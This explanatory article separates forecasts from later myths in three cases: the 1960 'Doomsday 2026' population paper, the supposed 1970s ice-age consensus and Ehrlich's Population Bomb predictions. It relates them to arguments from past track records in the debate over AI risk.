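# Misremembered expert predictions and the debate over AI risk

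## What is a misremembered prediction, and why does it matter for AI?

A misremembered prediction is a statement about the future that people later recall inaccurately. They may leave out a condition the forecaster attached, or the whole forecast may be a later invention. Stories about past predictions come up often in the debate over AI risk, which concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale. Doubters cite the ice age that scientists supposedly forecast in the 1970s, or the Y2K computer bug, while people who are worried cite warnings that nobody heeded. To judge whether such a story is accurate, it helps to distinguish the *prediction record*, which is what a forecaster actually said, from a *retrospective myth*, which is a later and widely repeated account that the record does not support.

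A good example is a prediction that came due in November 2026. On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. The paper's claim, given in one sentence beneath the title, was that human population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

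### The formula and the date

The simplest model of a population has a constant growth rate per head (births minus deaths). The population then doubles at fixed intervals, and however large it gets, it is finite on every date. A common refinement lets the rate fall as numbers rise, because crowding brings competition, and the population levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot supposed the opposite for human beings. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can hold off more of nature's hazards and live better, and its growth rate per head goes up. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and got

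$$N(t) = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the calendar year. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent.

For 1960, the bracket is 66.87, which is about 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion, reasonably close to the true number, which was roughly 3 billion according to Gibbs (2026) in the *Newsweek* article *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

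As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks to zero and the fraction grows without limit. The doubling time on this curve is always about half of the time remaining. With 67 years to go, the population needs about 34 years to double, then about 17, then about 8, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of 2026. No real population can do this. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) notes that the 1960 paper never implied that population could actually become infinite, and that the same exercise on world economic output would have yielded an infinite economy on Saturday, 23 July 2005. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the 1960 curve as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation holds only while the feedback from population to growth is weak, so it fails near the singular date,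 where the feedback is strong.

The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026. The actual population is around 8.3 billion, according to the *Popular Science* feature *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), so the formula's figure is about 25 times too high.

But Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, told Gibbs that the equation gave relatively accurate figures through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) fitted the same type of curve to newer data, which moved the singular date to 2030. The curve matched the data well from 1700 to 2000, but the real numbers diverged from it after that. The original equation was fairly accurate for three decades, longer than many population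 forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with *Newsweek*'s headline that the scientists "got it all wrong".

### The paper and the headlines

On 13 October 2026, a month before the predicted date, *Popular Science* ran a headline saying that scientists had predicted the end of the world. *The Week* followed on 10 November with *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026). Euronews published *Doomsday study's prediction of the end of the world* (2026) on 12 November, with a full headline that adds that the prediction "fails". *Newsweek* published its article on the predicted day. Most people will remember the headlines, although several of the articles are more careful. Gibbs, for example, interviewed two academics who explained the story's flaws.

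Such a headline is easier to compare with its source when the prediction is broken into five parts: who made it, what event they described, by what date, how likely they thought it was, and on what conditions.

| Part of the record | The 1960 paper | The 2026 headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Three authors in one university department | "Scientists", or a "study" |
| Event | The population curve goes to infinity | The world ends |
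| Date | Late 2026, give or take 5.5 years | 13 November 2026 |
| Probability | None stated | None stated; reads as certain |
| Conditions | Growth continues as in the past two millennia | None |

The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explained to Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the day of the week is meaningless.

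The authors share the blame with the journalists. They chose the word "doomsday". They wrote that on that date "the clever population annihilates itself", and that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", without stating a condition nearby. In their best-known line, our great-great-grandchildren are "squeezed to death". MacEachern doubts that they believed any of it literally, and thinks the theatrical presentation made the article memorable, since most readers were likely to get lost in the mathematics. That seems right, and it means the distortion began in the article itself.

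The 1960 paper also contains a forecast that the headlines left out. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would go on feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. The joke about the great-great-grandchildren rests on this forecast, since people who do not starve are left to be squeezed. DeGeurin grants that the authors were right about food so far: the world has stayed mostly fed. (Eight years later Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* took a much darker view of food.)

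Cohen's main criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula, which has no term for that choice, but less true of the paper, whose last section discusses how a society might hold its population steady. Von Foerster and his co-authors estimated that this would require cutting the average family to just over two children, and they discussed heavy taxes on larger families as one proposed means. They doubted that any of this would be easy, but they did not treat the curve as inevitable.

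### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and warnings

Much of the confusion comes from treating all sentences about the future alike. Suppose five people talk about world population in 2060.

An expert might say that the world's population will be ten billion in 2060, or that there is a 70 percent chance it will pass ten billion. This is a *forecast*, a statement of what she expects, and in 2060 anyone can compare it with the count. A single miss does not refute a 70 percent forecast, but a long run of misses would.

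Another says that if birth rates stay where they are, food prices will double. This is a *conditional forecast*, a statement of what will happen if some condition holds. It can be tested only if the condition comes true, so if birth rates fall, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

A population *projection* is a calculation of how many people there would be under fixed assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Its author vouches for the arithmetic but doesn't promise that the assumptions will hold. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, the demographer Keyfitz (1984) noted with some irony that statistical agencies answer only for working out the consequences of their assumptions, and leave users responsible for treating the numbers as forecasts. He added that publishing a projection practically encourages users to treat it as a forecast, while letting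 its author later deny having made one. So "it was only a projection" is sometimes a fair defence and sometimes an evasion, depending on how the author used the number.

A *scenario* is an illustrative story about a possible future that its author does not present as the most likely outcome. For example, a novelist or a planning office may describe a 2060 in which cities are empty in one region and crowded in another. Readers can fault a scenario for being impossible or useless, but not for failing to happen.

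The fifth person gives a *warning*, openly asking people to act. A warning may contain a forecast, a projection or a scenario, but its purpose is to change what people do. If they listen, the bad outcome may never happen, which makes warnings hard to score.

Taken alone, the 1960 paper's summary sentence is a conditional forecast that is true by algebra, since anything that follows that curve goes to infinity on that date. A population of 8.3 billion cannot refute it. The count does refute the expectation that people would stay on the curve, which the paper encouraged, at least in its joking passages. The paper was also meant as a warning, to "add some fuel" to the controversy over population control. It can fairly be recorded as a warning built on an extrapolation that worked for about thirty years and then failed badly. "Scientists predicted that the world would end" is a retrospective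 myth that the paper helped create.

### Six recurring distortions

The same few changes appear again and again when people retell old predictions.

- One person, or a small group, becomes "scientists". The three Illinois authors have undergone this, and in El Cronista's *El fin está cerca* they have also moved to Harvard.
- A scenario becomes a forecast. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) reported computer runs of a world model under differing assumptions, some ending in collapse and some not; Hecox, in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, recalls that the popular press fixed on its "dire predictions of future world collapse", and "predictions" is already the wrong word.
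- A condition drops out. This took fifteen days in the doomsday case, as the headline of Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) shows.
- A possibility becomes a certainty. The physicist Keay, in *Future Of The Human Race*, told New Zealand newspaper readers in 1961 that the forecast "cannot be entirely correct"; the headline above his article announced "Standing Room Only," Scientists Predict.
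- Someone alters a quotation, or makes one up. The 1960 paper has the great-great-grandchildren not starving "to death"; both Newkey-Burden and Gibbs close the quotation after "starve", a harmless trim, but one that a reader has no way to notice.
- Someone misreports the outcome. The *Wall Street Journal* called Y2K "the hoax of the century", according to Scientific American's *Apocalypsis du Jour Amnesia Forever*, a verdict that leaves out whatever the repair work prevented.

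These changes compound, even if nobody lies. Once people drop the condition from a prediction, it looks like an unconditional forecast, and anyone can declare it false if the date passes without the predicted event.

### What this has to do with AI

A *track-record argument* uses the outcomes of similar past warnings as a reason to believe or doubt a present one. DeGeurin comes close to making one when he opens his article on the 1960 paper by mentioning recent "hyperbolic anxieties over runaway, sentient artificial intelligence". He doesn't say that the paper is a reason to doubt warnings about AI, and he may not have meant to imply it. But a reader who has just learned that scientists once set a date for the end of the world, and that it was nonsense, will probably draw that conclusion.

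People arguing about AI appeal to past predictions in three ways. The most familiar argument is that experts predicted famine, an ice age and computer collapse, none of which happened, so the alarm over AI will also prove false. People who are worried about AI reply that past warnings were ignored and proved right, so ignoring this one would repeat an old mistake. The third argument is that AI researchers promised thinking machines long ago and did not deliver, so we should discount their successors' claims that powerful systems will arrive soon. This argument bears on when such systems will arrive, but is little help in judging whether they would be safe.

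Each version depends on different parts of the record being right. To call a past alarm a failure, one must show that somebody forecast the event, that the date has passed, that the forecast's conditions were met, and that nobody averted the danger. To call a warning ignored and vindicated, one must show that it identified the danger beforehand, clearly enough to act on, and that the people in charge disregarded it. To call a prediction a broken promise, one must show that a named researcher promised a described ability by a deadline.

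Both sides of the debate over AI risk can misuse the doomsday paper. A doubter may list it as a failed prediction of apocalypse, ignoring that its prediction was conditional. Someone worried about AI could say that scientists raised the alarm, humanity had fewer children, and disaster was averted. The first half of that story is roughly right, but nothing in the record shows that the paper caused the fall in birth rates. Cohen says only that people chose smaller families. People usually cite short lists of precedents, often three or four cases, so a single wrong entry can change what the list appears to prove.

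## Did scientists in the 1970s predict an ice age?

Some climate scientists in the early 1970s expected the world to keep cooling, and a few thought an ice age might be close. People now tell a much stronger story. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) recalls that in the 1970s "all the climate scientists believed an ice age was coming". If that were true, it would be a serious precedent, because an entire field would have raised an alarm and got the direction of climate change wrong.

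### Why anyone expected cooling

In 1963 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell combined records from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and cooled since then. By the early 1970s most researchers accepted this but could not explain it well, according to *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), a history and survey of the period's research. The usual estimate was a drop of about 0.3°C. In 1976 two researchers showed that most of the cooling had happened in the Northern Hemisphere, and that thermometers in the Southern Hemisphere showed warming.

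One possible cause was aerosols, fine airborne particles of dust, smoke and sulphate that reflect sunlight. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin argued that human pollution could account for the whole decline. Mitchell, on the same panel, disagreed because he calculated that there were too few particles. He allowed that their cooling effect might one day exceed the warming from carbon dioxide.

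Scientists were also studying that warming effect. Charles David Keeling's measurements had shown that carbon dioxide was accumulating in the atmosphere, and in 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling it would warm the world by about 2°C. The two kinds of pollution had opposite effects on temperature, and nobody knew which effect would be larger.

Meanwhile, geologists were working out the timing of past ice ages. Cores from the sea floor and ice caps, along with newly dated corals, showed long ice ages separated by short warm intervals called interglacials. The timing matched slow cycles in the Earth's orbit and tilt. Astronomers can calculate those cycles far ahead, so researchers could now make predictions about the next ice age. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues forecast a trend towards extensive northern glaciation over the next several thousand years. They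 said the forecast covered only the natural part of climate change, leaving out the burning of fossil fuels, and only the long-term trend, because the orbital cycles involved take 20,000 years or more.

### Rasool and Schneider's calculation

The idea that humans might cause an ice age owes a lot to *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, which Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider published in *Science* in July 1971. The two scientists, from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, wanted to know how large increases in carbon dioxide and in aerosols would each affect the average temperature.

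Rasool and Schneider represented the atmosphere as a single column of air with 60 layers. A planet's temperature is steady when the heat it radiates to space equals the sunlight it absorbs. Extra carbon dioxide traps some of the outgoing heat, so the surface warms until the two are equal again. They found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 0.8°C, and that ten times as much would warm it by no more than 2.5°C, because carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the heat it can in its main absorption band.

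Aerosols affect the other side of the balance. They reflect sunlight but hardly hinder the outgoing heat, so the surface cools, and in this model it cooled faster and faster as the haze thickened. With four times as much aerosol the temperature fell by as much as 3.5°C. If that lasted several years, they wrote, it "could be sufficient to trigger an ice age!" (The exclamation mark is theirs.)

They were much less sure that aerosols would quadruple. They cited an estimate that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in 50 years, but warned that it was hard to predict how much haze this would leave in the air. They could not rule out a fourfold rise within a century. They added in their final sentence that nuclear power might have largely replaced fossil fuels by then.

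The paper's forecast was conditional, and the condition was never met. The United States passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, other countries passed similar laws, and sulphate output fell. The absence of an ice age therefore does not refute the paper.

The calculation was wrong anyway. Critics found flaws within a year, and Rasool and Schneider conceded some of them. By 1975 Schneider and Clifford Mass had used data from volcanic eruptions to show that the original paper overstated the cooling from aerosols and understated the warming from carbon dioxide. The understated warming was visible in the original paper, where Rasool and Schneider acknowledged in an endnote that their figure was far below Manabe and Wetherald's.

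The most famous cooling paper of the decade also badly underestimated warming. In it, Rasool and Schneider wrote that if carbon dioxide rose by another 10 percent over 30 years, the warming might be as small as 0.1°C. Carbon dioxide rose by somewhat more than that, and the world warmed by 0.3 to 0.5°C between the 1970s and 2000, according to figures in Kirtley's (2018) *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*.

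Schneider was open about this, telling Discover in *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?* that he had talked about global cooling and had himself said "what was wrong with that idea within three years". In 1978 James Hansen and colleagues tested a model against the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed, and they concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger of the two influences.

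### What the National Academy of Sciences concluded

People on both sides cite *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975), a report from the National Academy of Sciences, the leading scientific body in the United States. The report concluded that nobody could yet make the forecast. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, quotes it as saying that without a better understanding of the "climate machine", "it does not seem possible to predict climate".

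A reader could still take the report as predicting an ice age. One passage, reproduced on the blog Weltsonne (2007), gives the length of past interglacials as 10,000 years, give or take 2,000, with a glacial maximum after each. The present interglacial has already lasted more than 10,000 years, so it is easy to conclude that it is due to end.

In a 2007 book disputing the dangers of global warming, Fred Singer and Dennis Avery said the Academy's experts had "hysterical fears" about a "finite possibility" of serious worldwide cooling. But a finite possibility only means a chance greater than zero, and people who say they can't predict the climate have to allow for one.

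### Counting the papers

Thomas Peterson was a climatologist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), William Connolley was a modeller at the British Antarctic Survey, and John Fleck was a newspaper reporter in Albuquerque. To find out what climate scientists had expected, they searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for papers from 1965 to 1979. Their main search terms were "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. They excluded conference proceedings and similar material, but included a few prestigious reports.

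A paper qualified if it projected climate change over decades to a century, or discussed some influence on the climate over that period. Most of the papers contained no dated prediction, but Peterson and his co-authors reasoned that scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and aerosols were increasing. They therefore classed a paper as "warming" if it estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, and as "cooling" if it estimated the cooling from man-made aerosols. "Neutral" papers projected no change, discussed both influences without predicting warming or cooling, or said that too little was known.

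They found 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. They also counted how often other authors had cited each paper up to 1983, as a rough measure of influence. The cooling papers had 325 citations, the neutral ones 424 and the warming ones 2,043. Rasool and Schneider's paper accounted for 144 of the 325. Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 paper had 306, nearly as many as all seven cooling papers together.

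The share of warming papers grew over time. Through 1974 the list has 5 cooling papers, 10 neutral and 13 warming. From 1975 to 1979 it has 2, 10 and 31. Peterson and his co-authors wrote that the possibility of warming "dominated" the literature "even then". That is a fair description of the late 1970s, but it is too strong for the early part of the decade, when warming papers were the largest group but not a majority.

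The method has other weaknesses. The authors acknowledged that nobody can reproduce their search exactly, because they followed references by hand. They describe no independent check on their classifications. Their citation counts include citations that criticise a paper. The classification rule also treats many conditional forecasts as unconditional ones. Someone who calculates the effect of doubled carbon dioxide is predicting warming only if they also expect the doubling and think that nothing else will cancel it. The same rule puts Rasool and Schneider's paper among the cooling papers, so it does not obviously favour one side.

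### The recounts

In 2016 Kenneth Richard published a much longer list on NoTricksZone, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. In *Massive Cover-up Exposed* (reposted in 2020), he counted 285 papers from 1960 to 1989 that he said went against a consensus on warming, including 220 from 1965 to 1979. He compared those 220 with the 44 warming papers in the 2008 survey and claimed an 83 percent cooling consensus.

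His rule was far looser. He listed a paper if it reported that the world had cooled since the 1940s, described harm from that cooling, or doubted that carbon dioxide had much effect. He argued that the scare had mainly been about the cooling already under way. That is a reasonable subject for a history, but whether scientists predicted an ice age is a different question.

Kirtley, who replied on the website Skeptical Science in May 2018, checked many of the entries. One is a 1972 study of mammal migrations that mentions armadillos retreating south after some cold winters but makes no forecast. Another is a 1974 paper in which Hurd Willett asked whether recent changes signalled an imminent ice age and answered with "an emphatic NO". A third is about a shrinking gap between daytime and night-time temperatures and gives an increased greenhouse effect as a possible explanation.

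Kirtley also found that Richard's evidence for his side listed three papers twice and included a quarter of the papers in the 2008 survey. Richard did not give his search terms or add any warming or neutral papers. Kirtley agreed that the 2008 survey had missed one paper on the list, a 1972 paper by George Kukla which forecast that temperatures might fall by about 1°C in the next hundred years.

A more careful recount, Angus McFarlane's *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth* (2018), appeared on the blog Watts Up With That in November. McFarlane merged the 2008 list with Richard's, removed papers that were irrelevant or out of period, and checked whether each one predicted that the cooling would continue. He moved 16 of Richard's "cooling" papers to neutral or warming, and invited readers to correct him. He did the recount to argue that if a consensus was wrong in the 1970s, climate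 scientists "could be wrong now".

| Count, 1965–79 | What makes a paper "cooling" | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Projects cooling, or estimates the effect of a growing cooling influence | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Richard | Reports past cooling, worries about it, or doubts the effect of carbon dioxide | 220 | Not counted | 44, from the 2008 survey |
| McFarlane | Expects cooling to continue or begin | 86 | 58 | 46 |

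How a paper is classified depends heavily on the rule used. In a two-page paper from 1970, George Benton noted that the world had cooled since 1940, calculated that carbon dioxide would cause about 0.6°C of warming by 2000 if its rise continued, and added that volcanoes probably mattered more than human pollution. Peterson and his co-authors classified the paper as predicting warming, Richard as predicting cooling, and McFarlane as neutral. McFarlane's choice is the easiest to defend, since Benton gave no overall forecast.

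McFarlane's decision to move a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and others from neutral to cooling is less convincing. Sagan and his coauthors estimated that changes in land use would lower the temperature by another 1°C by the end of the following century, "at least partially compensating for" the warming from carbon dioxide. If these changes offset only part of the warming, the temperature would still rise, and the phrase allows for that outcome as well as for no change.

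Disputes like these explain little of the gap between the totals. Even with all of McFarlane's changes to papers on the 2008 list, warming papers on that list still far outnumber cooling ones, 37 to 14, with 20 neutral. Cooling papers lead in his full count only because of the other 119 papers, of which 72 are cooling and 9 warming. Nearly all of those 119 come from Richard's collection, and McFarlane's own search added two. Richard built his collection by looking for evidence of cooling, so it can't be used to estimate how common such papers were. Kirtley objected to this one-sided search before McFarlane did his recount, but the objection applies to the recount as well.

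McFarlane did establish that seven is too low a count of cooling papers. The 2008 survey had found one paper in *Quaternary Research*, a journal about the geological period of the ice ages. McFarlane found 19 more and classed 15 of them as cooling. The original search evidently covered meteorology better than research on past climates. Nobody has yet run one broad search for both cooling and warming papers with a single rule, so the true ratio is uncertain.

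He also found 30 papers that mention a possible new ice age or a return to the "Little Ice Age", the cold centuries before about 1900. Their time scales range from a few decades to several millennia, so the count is a poor measure of how many scientists thought an ice age was imminent.

Later writers have dropped even Richard's qualifications. He listed 156 papers under the heading "Cooling Since 1940, Forecasts for Continued Cooling/Ice Age", which covers papers that only describe the past. May (2020), a blogger who accepts the recounts, writes that all 156 "predicted future cooling".

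### From a page in *Newsweek* to a false cover

The most quoted evidence for the scare is *The Cooling World*, a nine-paragraph article on page 64 of Newsweek's 28 April 1975 issue. Its author, science editor Peter Gwynne, wrote of "ominous signs" that the weather was changing and of a fall in food production that might begin in ten years. He reported that some scientists saw a return to Little Ice Age conditions and that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling, but he did not predict an ice age. The four scientists he named described recent observations or the sensitivity of agriculture to weather, and none offered a temperature forecast.

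The article is still alarming, and Gwynne has said different things about it. He told Scientific American in *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be* (2014), "I stand by it. It was accurate at the time." A few months later, in Inside Science's *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014), he admitted that he had not told the full story. He had linked the cooling to tornadoes without justification and predicted effects on food with "scant research to back it". In the same piece, the climatologist Gavin Schmidt explained that articles of the time had mixed up three separate lines of work, on measured temperatures, aerosols and the orbital timing of ice ages.

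Other magazines did this too, often with a headline much bolder than the text. *Science Digest* told readers in 1973 to brace themselves for another ice age, then explained that by "soon" it meant in 200 to 2,000 years. *Time* speculated in 1974 about "the harbinger of another ice age", but the only forecast it attributed to a named scientist was that the cooling might be temporary. Like the scientists, the press had no consensus. In 1975, the *New York Times* ran one article on a possible major cooling and another on a warming trend.

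People who retold the story dropped its remaining qualifications. Gwynne had written that meteorologists "disagree" about the cooling, and in the next sentence that they "are almost unanimous" about the harm to farming. A columnist in the Santa Barbara Independent merged the two sentences into the quotation "Meteorologists are almost unanimous", which left out the disagreement. The columnist also claimed that Gwynne had revealed that the Earth was heading for a new ice age. The radio host Rush Limbaugh described the story as a *Newsweek* cover story, though it ran on page 64.

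In the *Washington Post* in 2003, James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted the National Science Board as saying in 1972 that the present warm period should be drawing to an end, "leading into the next glacial age". He left out the words that came next, "some 20,000 years from now", and the following sentence, which said that human interference may well have put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened quotation on the Senate floor.

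The false *Time* cover goes further, since it isn't based on any real cover from the 1970s. It shows a penguin, the date April 1977 and the title "How to Survive the Coming Ice Age". Somebody made it from the cover of 9 April 2007, which used the same penguin to illustrate "The Global Warming Survival Guide". Logically Facts' *Digitally altered image circulated as 1977 Time magazine cover* points out that the forger kept the 2007 subheading about 51 things you can do.

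Graham Thompson's *Dear Mail on Sunday, Time is not on your side* (Greenpeace, 2013) reports that the *Mail on Sunday* printed the forged *Time* cover as evidence in March 2013. That June, Kirtley's *The 1970s Ice Age Myth and Time Magazine Covers* (2013) identified the source of the image, and *Time* disowned it within days. But in 2017 President Trump's deputy national security adviser left a printout of the cover on Trump's desk, and Trump believed it. The Week's *Trump's own staffers are reportedly feeding him 'fake news'* quotes an official's defence: "The broader point I think was accurate."

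Some people have since offered a genuine 1977 cover, "The Big Freeze", as a replacement. The fact-checking site Snopes read the article behind it and found that it was about a very cold winter and natural gas shortages, and did not mention global cooling.

### How worried were the scientists?

The official's broader point has some truth. In 1972 a conference at Brown University discussed how and when the present interglacial would end, and its organisers thought the matter urgent enough to write to the US president. Fabius Maximus' *An important letter sent to the President* (2009) reproduces their letter, which says that 42 leading American and European investigators attended. A 1974 CIA paper reported that the British climatologist Hubert Lamb had examined 27 forecasting methods, 22 of which pointed to cooling for the rest of the century.

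The critics' best evidence is a 1985 passage by Thomas Stewart and Michael Glantz, who wrote that "one could effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was of a move towards a new ice age. Richard quotes the passage but introduces it without the hedge, as a statement that this was the prevailing view. Even with the hedge, their judgement deserves some weight, because they were researchers writing only a decade later. It also fits the early years of the 2008 list, when warming papers were not a majority.

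Other scientists had expected warming throughout. A panel advising President Johnson warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide could cause marked changes in climate. In August 1975, less than four months after Gwynne's article, the geochemist Wallace Broecker forecast in *Climatic change* (1975) that the cooling would give way to pronounced warming within a decade or so, provided that man-made dust was unimportant. The 24 prominent climatologists surveyed by the National Defense University in 1977 tended to expect slight warming.

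By then the Academy had changed its emphasis. Its report *Energy and Climate* (1977) concentrated on carbon dioxide, though it still acknowledged that particles might have serious consequences. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and did not mention an ice age.

The record therefore shows that some scientists, a few of them eminent, worried that an ice age was coming, but there was no consensus that it was. The claim that the whole field wrongly predicted one is a myth that arose later. Someone arguing about AI can fairly cite the episode to show that able researchers sometimes publish frightening calculations with mistakes in them, and that magazines make the results sound more certain than they are. In this case, other researchers found the mistakes within a few years.

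## What did The Population Bomb predict, and what happened?

In The Population Bomb (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. This did not happen, and people who doubt AI risk can fairly cite his forecast as an alarm that failed. The forecast is genuine, unlike the story of the 1970s ice age, which attributes a few scientists' worry to a whole field. But critics have added claims that Ehrlich made only in fiction and blamed him for policies that others began, while some of his admirers describe the forecast as much milder than it was.

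Ehrlich studied insects at Stanford University and was almost unknown to the public when his short paperback appeared in May 1968, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. He and his wife Anne had written it quickly, though her name was not on the cover. Hardly anyone noticed the book at first, but by 1971 it had been reprinted 20 times, and Ehrlich eventually appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*.

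### The forecasts in the 1968 edition

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s in which "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", and added that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". He attached no condition to either forecast. He thought crash programmes to grow more food might save many lives but could not prevent the famines, and would only buy time unless governments also controlled population.

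Ehrlich was less certain later in the book. On page 36 he wrote that the scale of the famines was hard to guess. On page 44 he wrote that optimists expected the misery of 1968 to continue for perhaps two decades, while pessimists expected massive famines by the early 1980s. He thought most of the evidence "so far" favoured the pessimists, and that people should plan on the assumption that they were right. This position is much more reasonable than the prologue's, but it is still fair for critics to quote the prologue, since Ehrlich chose to begin with it.

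The second chapter contains three scenarios, which he introduced as "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, a war in Southeast Asia leads the United States to use nuclear weapons against Chinese bases in 1973, and fallout from China's reply kills more than 100 million Americans. The second ends with a nuclear war in 1980 that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. He offered the third as a cheerful one. In it the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, as many as half a billion people starve, and the rich countries then help to rebuild the worst-hit regions. (He called half a billion a fifth of the world's population. Nine pages earlier he had described the same number, correctly, as one person in seven.)

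Quoting any of these stories as a prediction is a mistake, but Ehrlich did write that they "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur", and he challenged readers to come up with a more optimistic story than the third. He evidently considered its half a billion deaths close to the best outcome anyone could hope for.

The revised 1971 prologue extended the period of the predicted famines to "the 1970s and 1980s". The scenarios seem to have changed in later editions too. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* describes an ice age in Kansas and a fever that kills 120 million people by 1974, and neither is in the 1968 scenarios. People can therefore quote different editions accurately and disagree about what the book contains.

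### Statements from outside the book

Lists of Ehrlich's failed predictions usually include some of his other statements, such as that 65 million Americans would starve in the 1980s. People sometimes trace this number to "Eco-Catastrophe!", a story he published in the magazine *Ramparts* in 1969, but it comes from "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", which he wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970. Both pieces are fiction, written as histories looking back on the disaster. The editors of *Ramparts* added to the confusion by introducing "Eco-Catastrophe!" as Ehrlich's prediction of the world in ten years if environmental destruction continued.

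In a talk in London around 1970, Ehrlich also said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. A journalist reported the remark, so the wording is second-hand. Even money means a probability of one half, which is still a terrible forecast, but people often repeat the remark without the odds, as if he had been certain.

Ehrlich's 1970 remark to CBS News is harder to excuse because it was a flat forecast in his own voice. He said that "the end will come" within 15 years, and explained that he meant an "utter breakdown" in the planet's capacity to support humanity. A post on the Canadian forum Milnet.ca misdates even this remark, placing it a year after the book, which would be 1969.

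| Statement | Where it comes from | What kind of statement it is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Prologue, 1968 | Forecast without conditions | Failed |
| The world death rate rises substantially | Prologue, 1968 | Forecast without conditions | Failed |
| Fallout kills more than 100 million Americans | First scenario, 1968 | Scenario | Not a forecast |
| 65 million Americans starve in the 1980s | *The Progressive*, 1970 | Fiction | Not a forecast |
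| England no longer exists in 2000 | Talk in London, around 1970 | Reported speech, at even odds | Did not happen |
| "The end will come" within 15 years | CBS News, 1970 | Forecast without conditions | Failed |

Journalists still make smaller mistakes about the book. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* describes the book's theme as mass extinction. Ehrlich did blame population growth for the loss of species such as the passenger pigeon, but extinction was not his main subject. He wrote that he had "shed no tears" for such animals in the book because he was concentrating on dangers to people.

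### How many people starved

Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed far fewer people than Ehrlich predicted. The World Peace Foundation at Tufts University catalogues famines that killed at least 100,000 people. Its *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts the deaths at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970, and at fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade up to the 1960s, and the number has since dropped to one or two million a decade, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. The worst famine of the period killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961, well before Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*.

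These numbers have gaps. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine deaths from the 1960s to the 1990s, especially in Africa. The catalogue also leaves out smaller famines and the chronic hunger that comes with poverty, as Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) explains.

Ehrlich also counted chronic hunger. He cited an estimate that 3.5 million people worldwide would starve in 1968 and, on the same page, another that malnutrition killed five million Indian children a year. The Indian figure is larger than the worldwide one, so the two estimates must have defined these deaths differently.

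Ehrlich predicted that hunger would soon get much worse. He called the 3.5 million deaths a year "a mere handful" compared with the numbers that would be starving in a decade or so. At 3.5 million a year, 35 million people would die in ten years, so even 200 million deaths in the 1970s would have meant nearly a sixfold increase. His defenders can use the broader definition to argue that hundreds of millions of people have died of hunger since 1968, but the total would pass 200 million in a little under 60 years even if the annual number never rose.

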